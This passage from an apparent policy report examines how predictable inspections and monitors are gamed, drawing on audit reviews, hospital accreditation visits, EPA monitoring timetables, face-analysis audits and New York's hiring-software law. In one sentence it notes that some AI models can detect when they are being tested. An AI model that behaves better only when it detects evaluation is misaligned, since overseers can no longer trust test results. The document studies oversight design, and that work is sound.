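Audits that passed, by contrast, fell in quality the next year, and the hours spent on them dropped the year after that. Deterrence can explain this, because the PCAOB is less likely to return to an audit that has just passed. Learning can explain it too, because a team can learn from a pass that its work was good enough and perhaps more thorough than it had to be, which leads the firm to do less checking. Audit firms that specialised in a client's industry did not relax after a pass. Their clients hire them for better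 work, so they have more to lose from a drop in quality.

Some of these changes may only be a return to normal after an unusually rushed or thorough year. That explanation is less convincing for the spillovers to uninspected audits, on which auditors also spent more hours if the same partner, or another team in the same office, had received a finding.

About 72% of the inspected audits passed. At that rate, 50 inspections produce 14 findings and 36 passes, so more teams have reason to relax than to work harder. Aobdia still judged the overall effect positive, because the PCAOB inspected only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits at each of the largest firms. Few teams could therefore relax after a pass, while the findings improved some of the audits that weren't inspected. He suggested adding random inspections to make the selection less predictable.

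More frequent inspection might also give firms less time to relax between inspections. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that clients of small and midsize firms that the PCAOB inspected every year had higher audit quality and paid higher fees than clients of firms it inspected every three years. But the PCAOB bases inspection frequency on a firm's number of public clients, so the annually inspected firms also had more experience with public companies.

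### Reviews that the team can see coming

*The effect of audit firm internal inspections on auditor effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi, 2023) also uses confidential PCAOB data, to study large audit firms' reviews of their own audits. Partners could often predict when their firm would review them and which audit it would choose. Their teams put extra effort into that audit, which made a good rating more likely.

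Teams immediately returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on the same client's audits for several years after a bad one. They therefore responded to their own firm's reviewers much as they did to the PCAOB's inspectors, although the extra work before a review depended on knowing where the reviewers would look.

Predictable reviews give the firm a misleading picture of its own work. In an invented example, a partner runs five audits, each with a 70% chance of meeting the firm's standard. Extra work on the one the firm will review raises its chance to 95%. The expected pass rate in the firm's reviews is then 95%, while the true average across the five audits is 75%. FSIS had a similar problem with chicken plants until it spread its sampling over the year.

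When the PCAOB inspects a firm, it examines the firm's internal review programme and can class it as deficient. In the published results, the extra work that followed a bad internal rating improved the client's financial reporting only if the PCAOB had not found the programme deficient. An earlier draft, Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, suggested that under poor programmes the extra hours probably went into excessive documentation. A team that expects reviewers to look for complete files may fill in more forms without testing the accounts any better.

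The shifts in effort appear in every version of the paper, but the findings on financial reporting quality changed between drafts. In the first version, Aobdia and Petacchi found no change in reporting quality or fees around internal reviews. The later draft reported an improvement in quality only under effective programmes, both before a review and after a bad rating. The published paper also reports some improvement in the year of the review, without limiting it to effective programmes. The link to programme quality deserves some caution, because a difference that appears only after researchers divide the data is more likely to be due to chance than one that was there from the start.

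Separate evidence suggests that the PCAOB's criticisms of firms' quality control reflect real problems. In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, Aobdia found that the largest firms did worse audits when the PCAOB had identified more deficiencies in their systems, and spent more hours on those audits for the same fees. Hours may therefore be a poor measure of how well a firm checks its work, including in the studies of what happens after an inspection.

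Firms also prepare for PCAOB inspections. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that firms work out which risky clients it might choose and send "an army of people" to review those files, according to Thomson Reuters's *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. Some of this is useful, since risky audits probably need the most checking. In a more extreme case, former KPMG leaders pleaded guilty to charges of fraud and conspiracy over leaked information about inspections, according to Compliance Week's *All Audit Inspection articles*.

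### Whether scrutiny takes effort from elsewhere

A team that does extra work on an audit it expects to be inspected may work longer hours in total or do less on other things. Doing less on other things is called displacement, and it can make overall quality worse even when every inspected item improves.

The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment on how 182 experienced auditors planned their hours within a single audit. They planned more hours for the accounts they thought inspectors would examine, even when those accounts were no more likely to contain an error, and took hours away from others. The experiment measured only plans, which a team might revise once the audit began. Aobdia and Petacchi's results do not show whether teams also take hours from their other audits, because a team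 could concentrate effort on one audit by either borrowing staff or working late.

Displacement could also happen inside the audited companies. When the law began to require audits of financial controls, managers might have neglected the controls that keep a drug pure or a pacemaker reliable. *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls* (Down, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2022) tested this with companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

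From late 2004, companies with more than $75 million of shares in public hands had to have their financial controls audited, while smaller companies did not. Down and colleagues compared the change in each group's chance of receiving a Form 483, the document on which FDA inspectors list deficiencies. FDA inspectors look closely at how a factory monitors its own production, so this outcome is a closer measure of internal quality control than injury counts or pollution readings.

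The newly audited companies became less likely to receive a Form 483 than the smaller ones. The estimated fall was 8 percentage points across the full sample and 17 points when the audited group included only companies worth less than $150 million. Down and colleagues describe these as falls of about 30% and 65%. Both percentages appear to use a starting rate of about 26%, which is probably too high for the audited companies worth less than $150 million, so the 65% is hard to interpret.

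On this evidence, scrutiny of financial controls improved factory controls instead of displacing them. The improvement was greatest among medical device makers, whose quality systems most resemble financial controls. Both involve regular management reviews and audits, and extra internal auditors hired for one can also work on the other.

A second, milder change in 2007 required smaller companies to assess and report on their own financial controls, but without an audit. Their FDA results did not change significantly. They improved relative to slightly larger companies, but the auditing standard for those companies became less demanding at the same time, so it is unclear which group's change produced the difference.

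The benefit was weaker in companies that were close to financial distress or had made frequent losses. Down and colleagues interpret this as displacement, with financial controls taking resources from compliance with FDA rules. A healthy company can respond to new scrutiny by spending more on controls of all kinds, but a struggling company has to choose which controls to fund, much as an audit team with a fixed number of hours has to choose which work to do.

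The study may also have missed temporary displacement because Down and colleagues left out the transition year, when companies and auditors were still learning how the new audits worked. Managers were probably busiest with financial controls then and had the least time for anything else. Some companies had no FDA inspection in a given year and so could not have received a Form 483, but the results held when the researchers looked only at years with an inspection.

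### PCAOB inspections in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities Spotlight* linked better inspection results at the larger firms to measures such as more on-site teamwork, more training for junior staff, and closer supervision and review. Firms had introduced many of these measures in 2023 while fixing earlier problems. The PCAOB did not test which measures improved results, and it had an interest in showing that its inspections worked, but the report is still unusually direct evidence that inspected firms changed their internal quality control.

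The results then improved so fast that they raised doubts. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the share of inspected Big Four audits with a serious deficiency was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The post gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone produced the Big Four's latest improvement. The improvement could still reflect a change in which audits the PCAOB chose or in how strictly it judged them.

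Ernst & Young attributes its fall in recorded faults to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. But the SEC also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. The four inspection reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The Blue Sky post suggests that the board may have removed findings after firms objected, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential. As with the Florida restaurants, a fall in recorded faults can mean fewer faults or a more lenient inspector. Later restatements will be a better test, because they do not depend on the PCAOB's inspectors.

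Logothetis, who became PCAOB chairman in February 2026, wants to redesign the inspections. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he said in April that they should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, and that this could mean inspecting more individual audits. In May the PCAOB announced an outside advisory group, the Inspections Modernization Council. Bramwell's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* cites a Financial Times report that the PCAOB was considering less inspection of individual audits and more grading of firms' quality control systems. Staff papers that the PCAOB (2026) released after the council's summer meetings discuss an inspection approach informed by firms' quality control, and changes to reporting and to how firms correct faults.

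The new model would be based on a standard called QC 1000, which requires each firm to design a quality control system around its own risks and file an evaluation of it every year. *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, in CFO Brew, reports that the PCAOB was due to consider narrow revisions in June, after firms and others complained that parts of the standard cost more than expected.

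Aobdia's work gives some support for paying closer attention to quality control systems. The biggest improvements followed criticism of the whole firm, and internal reviews seemed to work better where the PCAOB found no fault with them. Relying on firms' own assessments is riskier. If rating a client as risky makes an inspection more likely, a firm has a reason to rate it as safe, just as a chicken plant has a reason not to test for *Salmonella*. Internal review ratings can also overstate the quality of the firm's ordinary work, because teams prepare for the reviews. The PCAOB can detect either problem only by inspecting audits that the firm rated as safe or sound, including some the firm did not expect it to choose.

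## Hospital inspections and the Hawthorne effect

Audit teams worked harder on the audits they expected reviewers to choose, and a bad result could hurt their firm. The Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, is a change in people's behavior when they are observed, even without such a threat. Hospitals are a useful place to look for it because researchers can compare how many patients die when inspectors are present and when they are not.

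### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

From 1924 to 1927, Western Electric and a committee of the National Research Council varied the lighting at the company's Hawthorne Works to see whether brighter light made workers more productive. The workers were women in three departments who assembled telephone switches and wound coils of wire. The experimenters raised the artificial light from 4 foot-candles to as many as 36. In a final phase, they blacked out the windows and lowered the light to 1.4 foot-candles for one day. In the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the room got darker, because the workers responded to the attention. Later experiments with rest breaks and working hours seemed to confirm this.

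Nobody had formally analysed the lighting data, and most scholars believed the records no longer existed. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered them and called the remarkable patterns in existing accounts "entirely fictional". The 2009 working version explains that staff altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because workers always produced little on Saturdays.

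In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. The fall was probably seasonal, although a Hawthorne effect would also produce this pattern. In the second year, only one room took part, but output rose in all three rooms and fell in all three the next summer.

Levitt and List did find some weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the workers knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight. But a typical variation in artificial light changed output by less than 1%.

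Other research gives better evidence that observation can change behaviour. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve found some statistically significant effect. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the combined odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). At that ratio, if half of a group would normally do something, about 54% would do it while researchers were studying them.

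That average combines very different situations. Seven of the studies tested whether answering questions, for example about drinking, changed what people did, which has little to do with inspection. Others are closer to a hospital inspection. In one, by Eckmanns and colleagues, intensive care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse secretly observed them, and on 45% when they knew they were being observed. But the three studies of health professionals that had control groups found no effect.

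McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and that researchers should say what they mean by the term when they use it. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) looked for a definition after flu vaccination rose in both arms of their trial. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, they found that other researchers still defined the term unclearly or not at all.

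### Deaths during accreditation visits

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its surveyors watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes, among many other tasks. A hospital that does badly faces penalties, loss of accreditation and, in extreme cases, closure, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School.

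Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) tested whether patients do better during inspections. They used Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Hospitals did not know the inspection dates in advance, so they could not plan admissions around them. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, reason for admission and the procedures they had.

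| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Survey weeks | Surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 | −0.74 to −0.03 |

The adjusted differences account for patients' social and medical characteristics. For all hospitals, the difference amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the risk of death fell by 5.9% in relative terms.

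Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the researchers ran another check. They gave the hospitals random survey dates 1,000 times and calculated the change in deaths each time. The fall with the real dates was larger than 99.5% of those changes.

The true effect of a visit could be somewhat larger than the estimate. The study includes patients admitted a few days before the surveyors arrived in the comparison group, though some of them might still have been on the ward during the visit. The study also cannot measure any benefit from being ready for a visit all year, because that benefit would reduce deaths in every week.

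Several other measures did not change significantly, including infections with *Clostridium difficile* (a bacterium that spreads easily in hospitals), deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital and a combined index of patient safety problems. Miller mentions a small fall in preventable complications after surgery, but the researchers' own summary reports no significant difference in any of these secondary outcomes. Admissions and length of stay did not change either, so hospitals do not seem to have reduced deaths by admitting fewer patients.

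### Vigilance or fear of losing accreditation

Barnett and colleagues suggest that staff became more vigilant because someone was watching them. They point out that deaths fell without any improvement in the problems that surveyors focus on. If hospitals had only been trying to pass the inspection, one might expect those problems to have improved most.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study measured patient outcomes rather than the staff behavior that surveyors watch. Staff could wash their hands much more often for a week without a detectable fall in infections, which are uncommon and depend on many other things. A hospital that fears losing its accreditation also has reason to be careful everywhere, since it can't predict all the cases and procedures that surveyors will look at.

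Barnett told Miller that the effect may be like drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. But drivers slow down largely because the officer can fine them, so his comparison fits deterrence at least as well as the Hawthorne effect.

Miller reports that the improvement faded soon after the surveyors left. This fits the Hawthorne effect, but it also fits deterrence, because the next visit was usually at least 18 months away. The quick return to normal is clearer evidence against a learning effect, although a hospital might need more than three weeks to act on what surveyors told it, in which case the study would miss the benefit.

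The larger fall in deaths at teaching hospitals also fits both explanations. The researchers suggest that these hospitals have more staff and resources and have traditionally prepared intensively for accreditation. If managers put more senior doctors on the wards or cancelled other commitments for the week, patients could have benefited even if nobody worked differently under observation. The study had no data on staffing or on hospitals' own safety checks, so it cannot show which changes saved lives.

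### Tanzanian doctors and a visiting research team

In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) studied doctors and other clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania while a research team sat in on their consultations. The team had no power to penalize the clinicians. The researchers interviewed patients in detail about their consultations, including patients the clinicians had seen before the team arrived.

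According to patients, the quality of care was steady before the visit and rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived. It then fell steadily and began to resemble its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations, which a clinician seeing 20 patients a day would reach on the first day. The team was still there, so the effect faded sooner than one would expect from the Hawthorne effect.

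Fatigue probably does not explain the decline, because quality had been steady before the team arrived. Learning cannot be the main cause of the immediate rise, since the clinicians had not yet received any advice. They must already have known how to give better care.

Patients' accounts are an imperfect measure, and some patients may have paid closer attention, or given kinder answers, because researchers were in the room. McCambridge and colleagues also found the analysis complex and could not determine the sample size. Some clinicians may have suspected that the researchers would report to their employers, although one would then expect the improvement to last as long as the visit.

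If American hospital staff reacted in the same way, a surveyor who stayed on one ward would soon stop having an effect. A team that moved from ward to ward could keep producing new bursts of effort, so the Tanzanian result does not rule out a Hawthorne effect that lasts a whole survey. But the result makes awareness of an observer a less convincing explanation for a whole week of better care, unless something else, such as the threat to accreditation, sustained the effort.

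Later research measured the gap between the care Tanzanian doctors could give and the care they usually gave by how much quality rose when they were observed. In some organisations, doctors already worked close to their best without an observer. Good management can apparently get doctors to make much of the effort they make when observed, without relying on visits.

### Air monitors with a published timetable

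Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a comparison in which the penalty varies under a fixed timetable. The EPA uses monitors to judge whether each county meets national limits on airborne particles. Many monitors run only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and, if the problem continues, may lose federal approval for most highway projects.

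Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure particles in the air on both monitored and unmonitored days. The data cover 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. In simplified form, the model is

*log(particles) = βU + site effects + time effects + weather*

where *U* is 1 on an unmonitored day and 0 on a monitored one. The estimate of *β* was about 0.016, so pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weekdays and weekends rotate through a six-day cycle, and hardly anything else that affects pollution follows one, so the timetable is the likely cause.

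The gap was much larger when the county had more to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's average for fine particles was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. Zou found no gap when recent pollution was far below the limit.

Three further comparisons support his explanation:

| Sites | Difference between unmonitored and monitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitors that ran every day, using the six-day calendar as a test | None detected |
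| Over 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, mostly on the six-day calendar but with no legal limit to enforce | None detected |
| 490 six-day monitoring sites that closed | About 2.1% before closure, none afterwards |

The hazardous pollutant monitors are the most useful for separating deterrence from the Hawthorne effect, because they measured the air on the same days but a high reading broke no legal limit. If measurement alone made polluters more careful, pollution should have fallen around these sites too. The comparison is less decisive for people at work, because a factory manager probably feels less watched by a filter on a distant roof than a nurse does by a surveyor at the bedside.

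After monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back below their normal level on monitored days, so the official record understates pollution. Suppose that fine particles were always 7% higher on unmonitored days and that a county's monitor recorded an average of 14.5. The average over all six days of the monitoring cycle would be about 15.3, which is above the limit.

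Local governments seem to have helped arrange the cutbacks. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings and ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, an increase that accounts for roughly 100 of the warnings. He had no direct evidence of what individual factories did. But large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and so can shift production between days more easily than a coal power plant.

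Zou suggests more frequent monitoring as one remedy. At sites that monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitor cost about $21,000 a year to run every sixth day and $41,000 to run daily. Random dates would be harder to exploit, but local agencies would still need to know them because staff collect and analyse the filters by hand. The same problem arises whenever the subject of a test can detect it, as some AI models can.

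Running a monitor continuously does not solve the problem if the local agency can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### What reviews of hospital inspection found

The American hospital study showed an improvement that faded within weeks. It is harder to establish whether inspection can improve care for longer, because few researchers have compared inspected hospitals with a suitable control group.

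Flodgren and colleagues reviewed studies of external inspection in health care for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found only two eligible studies, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*. One was a randomised trial involving 20 public hospitals in South Africa. The other tracked rates of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, before and after a programme of infection inspections in British hospitals. Flodgren and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions from these studies about whether inspection works.

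Broader reviews look more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, 5 reported no benefit and none found overall harm. But several of these studies compared hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely with hospitals that did not. Patients were less likely to die in hospitals that followed the standards closely, but the standards may not be the reason, since a well-run hospital probably finds it easier both to keep patients alive and to satisfy an accreditor. The comparative studies that found lower mortality also covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

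### Sepsis care in Norway

A larger study of Norwegian hospitals followed patients for more than a year after an inspection. In 2016 and 2017, government inspectors visited 24 hospitals to examine how emergency departments detected and treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals served about 75% of the population.

Each hospital had two to six months' notice. The inspectors read patient records, spent two days at the hospital and published a report. They found substandard care at every hospital, most often delays in giving antibiotics. They also judged whether managers had a working system to monitor sepsis care and improve it when necessary. Managers then had to plan and carry out their own improvements, and the inspectors checked patient records again 8 and 14 months after the visit.

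*Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020) used a stepped-wedge design, in which inspectors visit every hospital but at different times. Hospitals still waiting serve as a comparison group for those already inspected. Six inspection teams each visited four hospitals, and a computer randomly assigned each team an eight-week slot. The researchers drew 7,407 patients from four periods, two before each inspection and two after, and examined the treatment of 3,082 of them in detail.

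| Care in the emergency department | Odds ratio after inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor saw the patient in the time set at triage | 1.28 | 1.07 to 1.53 |
| Staff took all vital signs within an hour | 1.78 | 1.10 to 2.87 |
| Staff measured lactate, a warning sign in the blood, within an hour | 2.75 | 1.83 to 4.15 |
| Staff observed the patient adequately | 2.20 | 1.51 to 3.20 |
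| The patient received antibiotics within an hour | 2.16 | 1.83 to 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.16 would mean, for example, that the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 50% to 68%. The inspectors had left long before the later measurements, so their physical presence cannot explain the improvement. The researchers also did not find that a voluntary national sepsis programme, which some of the hospitals had joined, accounted for it.

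Part of the improvement could have come from better record-keeping. If a record of vital signs, lactate or observation was missing, Husabø and colleagues assumed that staff had not done the task in time. A hospital that began keeping more thorough records would therefore appear to give better care. The researchers think this had little influence, because hospitals generally recorded these tasks automatically and patients with missing records tended to receive treatment later. The antibiotics result is less vulnerable to this problem, since they did not fill in missing times and only 7% were missing.

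The notice period may instead have caused the estimates to understate the effect of inspection. Some hospitals could have started to improve as soon as they heard about the inspection, and part of the "before" data comes from those months. *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* lists such anticipation among eight ways regulation can affect providers.

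The evidence on deaths is much less clear. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 11.1% before inspection to 10.5% afterwards, and the average stay fell from 7.1 to 6.2 days. After adjustment for age, sex and illness, the odds ratio for death was 0.81, a significant reduction. Also adjusting for the calendar year raised it to 1.25, and the difference was no longer significant (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.80). The study therefore cannot show whether the inspections saved lives.

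The estimate changed so much because most of the "before" patients came from a time when no hospital had been inspected, and most of the "after" patients from a time when all of them had. Only 1,433 patients came from the months in between, when the researchers could compare inspected hospitals with those still waiting, so they had little data to separate the effect of inspection from other changes over time.

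One measure of care worsened after the inspections. Staff were less likely to write adequate instructions when they sent a patient from the emergency department to another part of the hospital. Inspectors had not emphasised this task or required hospitals to report on it. The decline may have had another cause, but it is what one would expect if staff took time from tasks that inspectors ignored, much as auditors planned to do when they expected inspectors to examine particular accounts.

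Several features of the Norwegian inspections could explain why the improvements lasted longer than those in American hospitals. Hospitals learned where their care was slow, the public could read the reports, and managers had to show progress at two later checks. The study did not vary these features separately, so it cannot show whether learning or pressure made the improvements last. It measured patients' treatment but not how often hospitals reviewed their own sepsis cases. The data end around the second follow-up audit, so they do not show whether patients still received antibiotics as quickly once inspectors stopped reading the records.

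## Published tests of AI products

Outsiders can test many AI products without entering the company, whereas hospital surveyors have to enter a hospital to see how its staff work. AI testers send the product inputs, as a customer would, and record the outputs. They usually cannot impose fines, but they can publish what they find, as FSIS did with plants' *Salmonella* categories, and leave customers, journalists and courts to react.

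### Face analysis software

In May 2017 the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that developers could use to guess whether a face in a photograph was a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they pointed out that 79.6% of the people in one standard set of test photographs had lighter skin, as did 86.2% in another. A vendor that tested its product only on sets like these could miss a serious fault. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the faces by sex and by a skin scale that dermatologists use.

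All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two vendors.

| Vendor | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
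| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named vendors' error rates across all faces also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men barely fell, but they were already below 1%.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, without the company names. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. IBM had probably started work before the newspaper article, since its new version came only two weeks later. Chicken plants also improved before FSIS named any of them. The threat of publicity could explain IBM's speed, but IBM could also have acted because the paper described a fault that the companies' own tests may have missed.

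Raji and Buolamwini could not use difference-in-differences because they had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos. Even so, the named vendors very probably improved more than Amazon did. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the three named vendors. To match that, Amazon's would have had to start at 49%, about the rate expected from random guessing. Kairos's would have had to start at 40%, which is unlikely but possible.

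It is harder to say whether the named vendors improved because the study named them. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon for comparison after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first study. Neither choice was random, and Kairos already knew about the problem. The named vendors might also have been developing new versions already. The large gains for darker-skinned women suggest that the companies worked on the fault the paper reported, although that group also had the most room to improve. Buolamwini worked on both studies, and Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm at the time of the first, so neither study was wholly independent of what it assessed.

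Very little is known about the vendors' internal testing. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the retest. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. So the company did test by skin type at least once after the study, but its method made the product look much better. IBM and Microsoft also emphasised the need for diverse training data, and Microsoft set up a committee on AI and ethics. This evidence does not show whether either company went on to test each new version by skin type, or whether it had done so before 2017.

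The vendors' products could also have improved mainly on faces like those in the test. The vendors did not receive the photographs, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that a product might do well on that set and worse on other faces.

Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from recognising who the person is. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from most of the industry. When an algorithm had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. The laboratory did not measure how these algorithms had changed since 2018, so its results cannot show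 whether Gender Shades influenced them. But a similar fault was still common in face recognition after the three vendors had reduced the widely reported one in guessing sex.

These results are about old products. In June 2020, after protests over racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years by then, but the protests make it impossible to tell how much the study contributed to these decisions.

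### Hiring software in New York City

Gender Shades was voluntary research, but New York City requires some tests by law. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city does not require employers to act on a low ratio.

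For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in late 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates.

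An employer without a posted audit had not necessarily broken the law, because it might not use such software or might notify candidates by email. The law also covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. Anyone drafting audit laws for frontier AI developers has to decide who judges whether a developer is covered.

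Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, a small number for a city with so many employers.

The results employers did post look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken it down before the study began, though nobody outside the company knows why.

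Auditors in Gujarat produced clean records by inventing readings, but employers in New York could do so with honest audits by publishing only the good ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 audits contain a bad result, and that employers publish all 50 good audits and 2 of the bad ones. A reader would then see good results in 50 of the 52 published audits. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were doing this, and some of the audits may have been inaccurate instead.

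An employer has a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The highest penalty under the law is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost of not posting is about $5,500. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The chicken industry has a similar complaint about testing for *Salmonella*, but the employer also has to publish what it finds.

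The chance of a penalty was probably very low. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and candidates rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called its system ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found one.

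Here the recorded violations depended heavily on who did the inspecting, as they did in Florida's restaurants. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department underused the city's technology office, despite having arranged to get expert help there.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner, a larger staff and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has also warned companies about algorithms that might harm workers. Its record settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay, so enforcement against employers that ignore the hiring law is still mostly a possibility.

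Since December 2025, New York's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over practices that have a discriminatory effect, even if no one intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that it is risky to use a tool after an audit has shown such an effect, and also risky to use one without checking. In the deterrence model, the amendment raises *L*, the cost of a fault that reaches an applicant. It may also raise *G*, the extra cost of having found the fault and recorded it.

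Employers can partly avoid that extra cost. DLA Piper suggests that they ask outside lawyers to review their audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the lawyers' advice out of court. This could encourage internal checks without making job applicants any better informed. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller measured how often employers or software vendors ran their own checks, or whether hiring became fairer. The law changed one employer's conduct, though not by making it test more. That employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but used it elsewhere.

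### Private entries in a chatbot ranking

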